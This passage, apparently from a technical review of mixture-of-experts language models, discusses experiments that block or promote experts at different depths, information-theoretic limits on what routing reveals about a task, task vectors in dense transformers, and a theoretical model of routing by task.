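The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that they are statistically significant across languages. Results for single languages are noisy because, with 250 mathematics problems per language, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of 2.7 points. The researchers also tuned the margin and strength of the edit for each model, which could inflate gains of this size. In English, mathematics accuracy fell by 0.4 points in two models and 2.4 in Phi-3.5-MoE. This fits their explanation,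 since the router already selects these experts for English problems.

The same edit in layers slightly outside these ranges significantly lowered accuracy. Blocking experts never improved accuracy, and the harm also depended on depth. Blocking experts specialised in languages other than English did little harm in the middle layers but caused a large drop in accuracy in the early and late layers. The pattern was reversed when mathematics or medicine experts were blocked. If the task is defined by subject, this is good evidence that its specialised experts matter less in the late layers. But the edited ranges are wide, reaching 73% of the way through Qwen3-30B-A3B and 79% through GPT-OSS-20B, so it is unclear which layers within them produced the gains.

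Chen, Cai and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the middle layers, they raised the routing scores of experts shared between languages, with larger increases for experts that English uses more. Average mathematics accuracy in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, while the same kind of change in the early or late layers lowered it. Swahili gained 7.2 points, and the other five languages gained only 0.8 on average. Each language's accuracy is a multiple of 0.8%, so 0.8 points is probably one question out of 125.

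### Blocking language experts at three depths

Chen, Cai and colleagues also blocked the experts used almost only for one language, separately in the early, middle and late layers. As a control, they blocked the experts for other languages instead. The table gives averages over eight languages. Language consistency is the share of answers in the intended language.

| Layers edited | Accuracy, own experts blocked (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Consistency, own experts blocked (%) | Consistency, control (%) |
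|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | – | 90.9 | – |
| Early | 73.1 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Late | 78.4 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 90.8 |

The clearest case is French, where blocking the late French experts cut consistency from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%. The model could still solve the problems but almost never answered entirely in French. Swahili was nearly the opposite, with accuracy falling from 54.8% to 20.4% and consistency only from 90.8% to 85.6%. Late language experts therefore do more than set the output language, at least in a language in which the model is weaker.

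The small effect in the middle layers is less informative than it looks because the edit blocked fewer experts there. Those layers have the fewest experts exclusive to one language. The control shows that the damage is specific to the language, but it does not correct for the different numbers of experts blocked at the three depths.

### Do images draw routing away from mathematics experts?

*Seeing but Not Thinking* gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B the same mathematics problems as text and as clear images of that text. Accuracy was 92.8% on the text and 89.0%, 88.2% and 87.4% on three image versions of increasing visual complexity. In 68 to 73% of the cases where the model solved a problem as text but failed on the image, it had read the image correctly and then made a reasoning error.

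Most of the mathematics experts are in layers 6 to 42 of 48. In those layers, the version with lower accuracy also had routing that differed more from the text's, while near the input and output the three versions hardly differed. Three versions are too few to establish a link between routing and accuracy. *Seeing but Not Thinking* therefore tested the link in three models, using the soft edit to raise the scores of experts for each test's subject. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks. The random control raised the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts, in the layer range that worked best for each model.

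| Model | Middle layers | Unedited (%) | Random experts (%) | Middle only (%) | Middle and early (%) | Middle and late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 6–20 | 28.65 | 27.84 | 29.82 | 31.01 | 29.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 6–42 | 59.24 | 56.25 | 60.72 | 59.76 | 58.97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8–40 | 47.93 | 47.14 | 49.10 | 46.85 | 47.82 |

The best edit beat the random one by 2.0 to 4.5 points, so it matters which experts the edit promotes. It beat the unedited model by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Extending the edit to late layers lowered accuracy in all three models and removed the whole gain in two. But the "middle" of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B covers more than three quarters of its layers, and the comparison does not include editing the late layers alone.

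These gains do not yet show that images had misdirected the routers, because promoting mathematics experts might help with mathematics in any format. Applying the same edit to the text versions would test this. Bandarkar and colleagues found that promoting mathematics experts slightly lowered accuracy on English text, which suggests that the edit would not help on the text versions.

### Blocking planning experts shortens the reasoning

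Wang, Fayyaz and Peng blocked experts to change the course of a model's reasoning. They tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and cryptography. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they chose an edit on separate development problems, and every chosen edit blocked experts associated with planning. The models generated fewer tokens in all 16 pairings, with a median reduction of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen experts made the responses longer in 14 of the 16. A prompt asking for concise reasoning reduced the token count less than the edit did in every pairing.

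The savings come mostly after the model has found an answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B typically reaches its first answer 8% of the way through its reasoning and then starts one check after another, each with a new plan. The researchers went back to 314 points after the first answer and continued from each with and without the edit, using the same random seed. Without it, the next plan began a new approach 23 times and moved to finish 23 times. With planning experts blocked, the figures were 11 and 68. (The other continuations fitted neither category.)

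So the model still planned after losing its planning experts, but it planned to finish more often. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, blocking execution experts lengthened responses by 52%, because the model became slower at simple arithmetic. As Wang, Fayyaz and Peng acknowledge, an association between experts and a behaviour therefore does not show what those experts control.

If the task means the current reasoning behaviour, this experiment comes close to switching it through routing alone. It doesn't show at which depth the switch occurs, because the edit blocks experts in many layers at once. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one such edit blocks 200 of the 6,144 layer-expert pairs. Blocking experts in one group of layers at a time, with the same number blocked in each group, would narrow down the depth.

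### How much masking do late layers tolerate?

Sharma and colleagues blocked experts in the 40-layer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while it translated code between programming languages. In each edited layer, they blocked the experts whose weights had the smallest norm. They counted an output as acceptable, broadly, if it was valid code and close to the unedited model's output.

| Layers edited and share of experts blocked | Experts blocked | Acceptable outputs out of 300 |
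|---|---|---|
| All layers, 30% | 3,040 | 150 |
| Late layers, extended downwards in groups | 4,080 | 213 |
| 30–39, 40% | 1,020 | 249 |
| 35–39, 50% | 640 | 250 |
| 30–34, 35%; 35–39, 55% | 1,145 | 255 |

The first row differs from the last three in both the depth of the edit and the number of experts blocked, since the uniform edit blocked 2.7 to 4.8 times as many. The number blocked cannot be the whole explanation, because the schedule that extended down from the late layers blocked a third more experts than the uniform edit and still had 63 more acceptable outputs.

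A smaller test with 100 programs blocked 40% of the experts in one region at a time. With blocking in layers 0–9, 64 outputs were acceptable, compared with 67 for layers 10–29 and 80 for layers 30–39. The first and last regions have the same number of layers and blocked experts, so the difference between them reflects depth. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of outputs as independent.

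The test is not evidence that late layers tolerate masking better than middle ones. The middle region has twice as many layers as the late one, and it lost 1.65 outputs per layer, compared with 2.0 in the late region and 3.6 in the early one. Damage may not add up evenly across layers, but a comparison with almost equal numbers of blocked experts also shows no clear advantage for late layers. Blocking 50% of the experts in layers 30–39 (1,280 experts) left 241 of 300 outputs acceptable. Blocking 40% in those layers and 10% in layers 20–29 (1,270 experts) left 236, a difference that chance could easily explain.

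The experiments cover one model and one type of task, with a single run of each edit. The edits keep the experts with the largest weights, and eight experts still process every token. With the uniform edit, the model often wrote valid code for a slightly different problem from the one in the prompt. Changing expert selections can therefore alter which problem a model solves, although an edit to all layers does not show at what depth this happens.

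### The last layer and the next token

Engmann and colleagues found that late layers were more sensitive to the removal of experts. They set the outputs of the highest-weighted experts to zero at a single token and layer of OLMoE, then measured the loss on the next token. Removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 at layers 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9, but by 0.431 at layer 15, the last. A few tokens accounted for most of the increase, and the median increase was below 0.02 even at layer 15.

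They also tested whether the router's weight for an expert at a token predicts how much that expert matters there. At each of 200 tokens, they compared the effect of removing the selected expert with the highest weight to that of removing the one with the lowest. Across the three models, the difference survived correction for multiple tests only at OLMoE's last layer, where Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was 0.231 (p = 0.0013). If the differences at that layer followed a normal distribution, removing the higher-weighted expert would do more harm at 59% of tokens.

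The evidence for the OLMoE effect is weaker than its p-value suggests. A second test, which does not assume normally distributed data, gave p = 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues dismissed a similar effect of another statistic at Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer (d = 0.222, p = 0.002) because the same test gave p = 0.036.

Yoon and colleagues replaced selected experts instead of removing them. They took solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B that had reached the right answer and changed the selection for one token at one layer. For each token they tried 32 other sets of eight experts, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest scores, and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token. For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. The table covers the tokens where this probability averaged 50% or less across the alternative sets.

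| Layer | Share of all tokens | Probability with the router's selection | Probability with the best selection | Gap in points | Router's selection is the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 11.4 | 4.1% |
| 24 | 8.5% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 12.8 | 2.9% |
| 47 | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 | 0.8% |

The wider gap at layer 47 shows that expert selection still strongly affects the next token at the very end of the model. It is weaker evidence that the router chose badly, because picking the best of 33 selections in hindsight produces a gap even if the alternatives differ only by chance. Yoon and colleagues also created the alternatives by adding random noise to the router's scores, so the original selection lies at the centre of the sample. If noise raises the next token's probability about as often as it lowers it, the original selection will seldom be the best or the worst.

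### Retraining only the routers

Yoon and colleagues then trained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, to favour the better alternatives. On competition mathematics, both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B became slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Late routing can therefore affect whether a model succeeds at a task without changing which task it performs.

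In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE's routers a summary of recent attention weights in addition to the hidden state, and trained only the routing parameters. Accuracy on school mathematics was 3.37 points higher than in a control trained the same way without the summary. Adding the summary at all layers could harm the recall of facts. The gains in mathematics persisted when the researchers added it only in deeper layers, which suggests that these gains did not depend on changing early routing. The best depth for this change therefore depends on the type of task.

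Kosmopoulou and colleagues also found that changing the routing at one layer strengthened attention sinks at the next. Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of attention almost regardless of their content. An edit to a router can therefore affect the output through later attention layers as well as later experts, so its effect is harder to attribute to the edited layer.

### What a layer's position alone would predict

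The results for late layers look less contradictory once we compare the designs.

| Study | Edit | Extent | Outcome measured | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Blocks experts; others replace them | Every token, many layers | Whole program | Early layers |
| Engmann and colleagues | Sets outputs to zero | One token, one layer | Next token | Last layer |
| Yoon and colleagues | Swaps selected experts for others | One token, one layer | Next token | Last layer |

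An error introduced by changing expert selection at an early layer passes through every later layer. Suppose each layer enlarges an error by 3%. An error at layer 0 will then be 2.8 times as large at the output as an equal error at layer 35, because 1.03³⁵ ≈ 2.8. When the change applies to every token, attention can also combine errors from many positions. Early layers would then look more sensitive to the change than late layers, even if the model worked out the task in the late layers.

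Later layers may also correct an error, especially if it affects only one token and the rest of the context is intact. No later layer can correct an error at the last layer, which Yoon and colleagues give as a reason for the wider gap they found there. A layer's position alone could therefore explain both why broad masking does more damage in early layers and why a single edit has more effect in late ones, so neither pattern shows where the decision is made.

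Masking also tests only whether the model needs certain experts. If it needs them to write French, blocking them stops it from answering in French, whether it settled on French at layer 5 or at layer 45. To show that late routing can choose the language, researchers would have to make a model answer in French by giving it the late expert selections of a French prompt.

### Transplanting routing and hidden states separately

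A direct test would copy either the expert selections or the hidden states from a run on one task into a run on another. The two prompts could be "French: hot" and "Opposite: hot", whose correct answers are "chaud" and "cold", assuming they have the same number of tokens. Researchers would run both prompts and record the hidden states and expert selections at every layer. The French prompt would be the donor and the opposite prompt the recipient.

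For the routing transplant, they would rerun the recipient with the donor's expert selections from layer ℓ upwards, without copying any hidden states. For the hidden-state transplant, they would copy the donor's hidden states into the recipient at layer ℓ but keep the recipient's original expert selections from that layer upwards. These selections must be fixed because replacing the states of all tokens would otherwise reproduce the rest of the donor's run.

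The outcome should measure which task the model performs. Let D be the log-probability of "chaud" minus that of "cold". The transfer score is

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the preference between the answers matches the donor's. If D is −6 for the recipient, 6 for the donor and −3 after the edit, then T = 3/12 = 0.25.

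| Routing transplant | Hidden-state transplant | Interpretation at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Expert selections determine the task |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The hidden state determines the task, whichever experts run |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | Both contribute |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Neither is enough alone, or the edit has disrupted the model |

Repeating this for every layer ℓ would give two curves. The depth at which the routing curve falls to zero would be the point after which expert selections can no longer switch the task. A control should transplant from another prompt of the recipient's own task, such as "Opposite: tall", to reveal any damage from sending tokens to unsuitable experts. For the result to be useful, "chaud" must also become likely in absolute terms, because a damaged model could stop predicting "cold" without performing the French task.

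Two studies have each done part of this experiment. *Seeing but Not Thinking* showed Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B an image of a digit followed by a sum such as "+ 2 =". At one layer at a time, the researchers subtracted the hidden-state vector for that digit from the image tokens and added the vector for another. The answer changed to match the new digit in more than 90% of cases at layers 8 to 42, but much less often in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the output was already determined by then. Another possible explanation is that attention had already copied the digit to the token that produces the answer, which the edit didn't change. The task also remained addition throughout, and the routers could still select different experts in response to the edit. Yoon and colleagues replaced expert selections without copying hidden states, but they chose the replacements from the same token's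 own high-scoring experts, not from another task.

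## Do routers work out the task, or read it from the hidden state?

Expert selections can reveal only information already in the hidden state, and models without routers also represent the task most clearly around their middle layers. Both points suggest that a router mostly reads the task from the hidden state. But every selected expert changes the hidden state that later layers receive, so routing can still help work out the task.

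### A selection cannot hold more than the hidden state

Let h be a token's hidden state, S the experts selected for it and Y the task label. The router computes S from h, so S adds nothing about Y once h is known, and I(S;Y | h) = 0. The information that h and S jointly carry about the label can be split in two ways:

$$I(h,S;Y) = I(h;Y) + I(S;Y\mid h) = I(S;Y) + I(h;Y\mid S).$$

I(S;Y | h) is zero and I(h;Y | S) cannot be negative, so I(S;Y) ≤ I(h;Y). This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that a selection S never carries more information about the task Y than the hidden state h it is computed from.

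The same reasoning applies from layer to layer if we take the hidden states of all positions together. Call them H at layer ℓ. While a model processes a fixed text, these states determine those at the next layer, so

$$I(H_{\ell+1};Y) \le I(H_\ell;Y).$$

Information about the task can still increase at a single position. In "French: hot" and "Opposite: hot", the token "hot" starts with the same embedding, which carries 0 bits about which of the two tasks the prompt sets. After attention brings in information from the first word, the state at "hot" can carry the full bit, which was already in the prompt at the first word's position.

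Information about the prompt need not decrease with depth. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, and gradient descent almost surely never lands in the small set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

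The last token's final state depends on the states of all positions at any earlier layer, so those earlier states must also differ between prompts. If the prompt determines the label, the states at every layer contain all the information about the label, and the true information curve stays at its maximum across layers. The proof requires smooth components, so the theorem does not directly cover MoE models, where top-k selection makes the output jump when two experts swap places in the ranking.

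Information may be present in a hidden state but still be hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that, for GPT-2, exactly one text fits a given set of final-layer states, but finding it efficiently is difficult.

### A peak marks where the label is easiest to read

Suppose a hidden state holds two features, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether they agree. A router with two experts compares two linear scores, so reversing the signs of both features reverses its choice. It therefore sends (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to different experts, and does the same with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each expert receives one state where the features agree and one where they don't, so the choice of expert carries 0 bits of information about the label.

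Suppose a later layer writes the product ab into a third component. The next router can select on that component alone, and its selection carries 1 bit about the label. The hidden state held the full bit at both layers, but the routing curve rises from 0 to 1 because the later state contains the label in a form that a linear map can use.

Qwen3-30B-A3B provides a real example. Chen, Cai and colleagues describe its middle layers as largely language-agnostic, yet its routing separates languages again near the output. Late routers can only use what the middle layers pass on, so by the inequality, the middle-layer states of all positions together must hold at least as much information about the text's language as the late selections do. The dip in the routing curve therefore cannot mean that the model has lost this information.

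Which layer looks best also depends on how the hidden states are read. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of 25 mostly dense text models on 13 datasets. When the probe used the average of all tokens' hidden states, the best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1% of runs. When it used only the state of a special token that some models use to summarise the input, the best layer was in the late part in 66.8% of runs. The models are small, with at most 581 million parameters.

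The middle layers are not always the best place to read meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improve up to the middle layers, then get worse before recovering near the top. Features of the wording are also hardest to recover in the layers where these probes get worse, so losing surface detail does not immediately make meaning easier to read.

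### Do different hidden states always produce different routing?

Avinash states as a proposition that if the distributions of hidden states differ between tasks, the distributions of routing differ too. The proof sketch argues that the router computes its probabilities from the hidden states, so different states must lead to different outputs. This doesn't follow, because many hidden states can lead to the same output. Take a router with two experts, whose rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0):

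| Kind of text | Hidden state | Router logits | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (1, 2) | 1, −1 | 1 |
| Story | (1, −2) | 1, −1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | (3, 2) | 3, −3 | 1 |

Code and stories differ only in the second component, which does not affect this router's logits. The hidden state identifies the kind of text with certainty, but the routing is the same for both. Mathematics differs from code in the component that affects the logits, so the logits differ, but the router still selects the same experts. Since Avinash's routing signatures count selections, this case is also a counterexample to the proposition.

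In a trained model, a difference between tasks would rarely lie entirely outside the part of the hidden space that the router can read. If the difference pointed in a random direction in Qwen3-30B-A3B's hidden space, about 6% of its squared length would fall in that part. The proposition may therefore often hold approximately, although such a small share might not change many expert selections.

The reverse statement is true without exception. If routing distributions differ between tasks, the hidden states must differ, because identical distributions of hidden states would produce identical routing. Avinash's classifier shows how useful this can be. An accuracy of 92.5% on four equally common categories implies, by Fano's inequality, at least

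$$2 - h(0.925) - 0.075\,\log_2 3 \approx 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the category, out of a possible 2. If that accuracy holds for new prompts, the hidden states contain at least 1.5 bits too. A failure to find the category in the routing would have set no such limit on what the hidden states contain.

### How the geometry of hidden states shapes expert use

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick turn the link between states and routing into a bound. Let P be the router matrix and Π the projection onto the few directions in which the hidden states vary most. For two tokens i and j,

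$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert .$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' router logits. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states multiplied by the strength of the router's response to the main directions. The last term covers all remaining directions and is small if the states vary little along them. Suppose this last term is negligible, the response strength is 2 and the states are 0.1 apart. Then each logit differs by at most 0.2 between the tokens, so both go to the same experts if either token's gap at the cut-off is above 0.4.

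They tested this on the middle layers of five models by plotting, for every pair of tokens, the distance between hidden states against the distance between logits. The points form a triangle because pairs with similar states have similar logits, while pairs with very different states can have either similar or different logits. Whole passages show a comparable pattern in some of the models. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but the triangle only supports "sufficient", since very different states can also produce similar routing.

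On this account, specialised experts reflect differences between hidden states, and the generalist experts that receive tokens from every subject probably reflect what the states have in common. Load balancing limits how much of the routing this shared part can explain. Each hidden state can be written as a shared vector μ plus a part ξ that varies between tokens. If μ raised some experts' logits more than others', it would push every token towards those experts. Training with a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of experts, therefore pushes the router towards a state where μ adds the same amount to every logit and doesn't affect the selection. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for a simplified loss and small logits. In real training the loss is only one term among several, so some generalists can remain.

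In GPT-OSS-20B, the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike with depth. After layer 11, however, the router's outputs do not become much more alike, because the router responds less to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini, which was trained without a balancing loss, does not show this weakened response. But the two models also use different optimisers, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

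Most tokens in a small training batch may come from one subject. A balancing loss computed on such batches would train the router to ignore the subject, because the tokens share it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this may explain why Qiu and colleagues found that balancing over small batches removes specialisation by topic. If they are right, a choice made for training efficiency can keep the subject from showing in the expert selections, even if the hidden states represent it clearly.

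They also found that late routing in GPT-OSS-20B fails to reveal the topic only while the model reads its prompt. In the later layers, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts, but the two patterns of expert use diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. Restricting the last two layers to 12 of their 32 experts raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but hurt prediction much more on generated answers. The researchers suggest that GPT-OSS starts every response with the same formatting tokens, which would make the late hidden states similar whatever the prompt. The model must still have kept the topic, since its answer depends on it. An information curve for this model would depend on whether a study recorded prompts or answers.

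Routing can also differ when the problem is the same. The researchers compared the experts that three MoE models used to process solutions to 30 competition problems, written by various other models. Solutions to the same problem written by two different models shared only about 60% of the most-used experts, roughly as many as solutions to two different problems written by the same model. If the task is the mathematical problem, the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the task does.

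### Task vectors in models without routers

If the task is also clearest in the middle layers of dense transformers, which have no experts, routing probably doesn't produce that pattern.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts that define a task by example, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the final query with an unrelated one, "Plum", and recorded the hidden state at the last arrow after a given layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the recorded one. At the best layer, the model kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy it reached with the examples. With "Corn →" alone and no replacement, accuracy was only 10 to 20%.

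The best layer was at a similar intermediate position in models of different sizes and with different numbers of layers. This recalls the possibility that MoE models need a certain number of layers, rather than a certain fraction of their depth, to make a label readable. The drop after the best layer has at least two possible explanations. The later layers may no longer be able to take up a new task, or the recorded state may already contain the answer for "Plum".

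In another test, the prompt's examples showed one task, but the inserted vector came from a different task. The model performed the vector's task correctly 77 to 95% of the time in three pairs of tasks. This model has no experts, so a hidden state can switch the task without expert routing.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such vectors to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that no rule was visible, then replaced one head's output with its average output from correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, ten heads, mostly in early-middle layers, had the largest effects. Adding the sum of their average outputs to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the same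 method with more heads raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%.

The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. They infer that the vector triggers later nonlinear computation rather than simply pushing the output towards the right words. In an MoE layer, attention runs before the router, so heads like those the vector came from could pass the router an already formed representation of the task. But the search covered only attention heads, so it cannot rule out that feed-forward blocks helped form the vector.

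### How the task changes form in later layers

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a task vector as the average hidden state for one task minus the average for all tasks. If tasks and tokens contribute separately, then after a long context

$$h \approx \mu + \theta_{\text{task}} + \nu_{\text{token}},$$

where μ is the overall average, θ the task vector and ν the contribution of the current token. They tested this in small six-layer transformers trained on random sequences in which each task has its own probabilities for what follows each token.

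| Layer | Variance that task and token leave unexplained | Share of explained variance due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 51.2% |

By the last layer, task and token together account for almost all the variation in the hidden state, but about half of that depends on the specific combination of the two, so one direction per task no longer describes the state well. This may be because the state now has to represent the next token, which depends on both the task and the current token. The task could therefore be harder for a simple probe or a router to read in the last layers, even though the state still reflects it.

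Removing the task directions from the middle layers of this model reduced the benefit of context by more than 100% on familiar tasks, but by only 13% on unfamiliar ones. The task directions also accounted for most of the hidden state at mid-depth in all but one (Gemma-3-4B) of twelve pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence from the pretrained models is observational, and Yan and colleagues do not establish how the last layers of these models re-encode the task.

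Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified a complete circuit for recognising a task in two-layer transformers. The models had to work out which of K known random processes had produced a sequence. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring tokens as λ, and attention in the second layer averages these codes into a task vector:

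$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(x_0,x_1) + \lambda(x_1,x_2) + \dots + \lambda(x_{n-1},x_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(x_n,\varphi).$$

Here x₀ to xₙ are the tokens read so far. The second feed-forward block, ψ, combines the task vector with the current token to predict the next one. When the researchers copied φ from a sequence generated by process B into one generated by process A, the model predicted as if the sequence came from B. During training, the information in φ about the process grew towards its maximum of log₂ K bits.

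### When the answer becomes readable

Task vectors can work many layers before the answer becomes readable. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on each of six dense models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the correct answer first became readable with the logit lens at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer at any layer. A small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded in only five of those 10. In only three combinations was the answer readable but steering ineffective.

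These tests probed for the answer in runs without steering, so the task itself may still have been readable. But they show that the depth where a probe finds something can be far from the depth where changing the hidden state has the most effect.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for the layer where a model settles on its answer to a multiple-choice question. They ranked the options at every layer with the logit lens and picked the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer improved most. This was layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B, or 56 to 80% of the way up. Each model's layer was the same across datasets, except in 2 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

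Calling this a "decision" may be too strong. Some layer will always show the largest improvement, even if the change is gradual, and the jump may partly reflect where the logit lens can first read the answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on common-sense questions jumped from 26% to 87% at this layer and then stayed level, which looks like a settled answer. Llama's rose from 24% to 63% and later reached 80%, so at least some of its answers changed in the remaining layers.

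| Study of dense models | What the researchers measured | Where it was strongest or settled |
|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | Effect of inserting a task's hidden state | Intermediate layers |
| Todd and colleagues | Effect of adding a function vector | Early-middle layers |
| Yan and colleagues | Share of the hidden state in task directions | Middle layers, with one exception |
| Nadaf | Effect of adding a function vector | Layers 2–8 |
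| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Ranking of answer options | 56–80% of depth |

This is roughly the spread found for routing, so the pattern can arise without a router. The evidence would be stronger if someone had applied the same measure to matched dense and MoE models. *The Expert Strikes Back* matched such models by active parameters where possible, but compared them only at each model's best layer. OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B both have 16 layers, so they would be a convenient pair to compare layer by layer.

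### The selected expert changes what the next router reads

The data-processing inequality cannot show that routers are passive, because it applies to every part of the network. Attention and dense feed-forward blocks don't add information about the prompt's task either, so working out the task must mean putting information that is already there into a form that later layers can use.

In the example with two features, some component has to compute the product ab, and an expert can do it. Suppose expert 1 computes the product and expert 2 adds nothing. The first router's choice still carries 0 bits about whether the features agree, but it determines whether the next router's choice can depend on that agreement. A routing choice can therefore be essential to working out the task even at a layer where it carries no information about the task.

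In the circuit that Gibson and colleagues found, for example, the code λ for a pair of tokens must be nonlinear, because an average of linear codes would record only how often each token occurs and not which token follows which. In their dense model, the first layer's feed-forward block supplies the nonlinearity. If that block were an MoE layer, its router would select the experts that build the task vector, and the second layer's router would receive the completed vector. The same model would then have one router that helps work out the task and another that reads it from the hidden state.

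Large MoE models show signs of both roles. Removing the output of one early expert in OLMoE changed expert choices many layers later, and blocking planning experts changed how models continued their reasoning. Both results are hard to reconcile with routing being only a by-product of the hidden state, though neither shows that a router worked out which task the prompt had set.

### A proof that routers can sort by task

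*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with a single MoE layer can send each task to its own expert. A task in the paper consists of sentence templates and a table of facts. For example, the template "⋆₁ is in ⋆₂" with the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain produces "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain".

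The construction uses two attention heads. One outputs a vector that depends only on the template and the position reached in it, and the other outputs a vector that depends only on the subject, such as "Paris". The router ignores the subject. Because the template vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can assign each of them to the expert for its task. That expert then continues the template or looks up the fact. If no template has more than L tokens and every table has fewer than N facts, an expert for a task with t templates needs at most Lt + N neurons. For five templates of up to 12 tokens and tables of up to 200 facts, N is 201 and the limit is 261 neurons.

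The proof sketch seems to assume that the words read so far identify the template. In the paper's example, a second task has the template "⋆₁ is spoken widely in ⋆₂". After "Paris is" or "English is", the only template word is "is", so the output of a head that ignores the subject doesn't identify which expert the router should use. The proof also requires the hidden state's width to grow with the number of templates, whereas a trained model has to fit all its tasks into a fixed width.

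The theorem shows that sorting by task is possible without many layers or a complicated router. It does not show that training finds such a solution, or that a deep model with eight experts per token would use it. Nandakumar and colleagues suggest that in deep models, early attention layers could parse the sentence and later routers could choose experts that store the relevant knowledge, but leave this to future work.

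Their own experiments suggest that training does not produce task-specific routing without help. They trained one-layer MoE models on facts from 50 relations in a knowledge base, with five templates per relation. With the usual training objective, with or without load balancing, the routers spread tasks over many experts. Clear task-specific routing appeared only when they added a loss that rewarded sending each token to the expert assigned to its task. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so routing by task made little difference to how well these models performed the tasks.

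Even in the theoretical construction, attention identifies the task and the router reads the result. The router's choice still matters because each expert stores only the facts for its own task, so a question about Paris sent to the expert for languages would get no useful answer.
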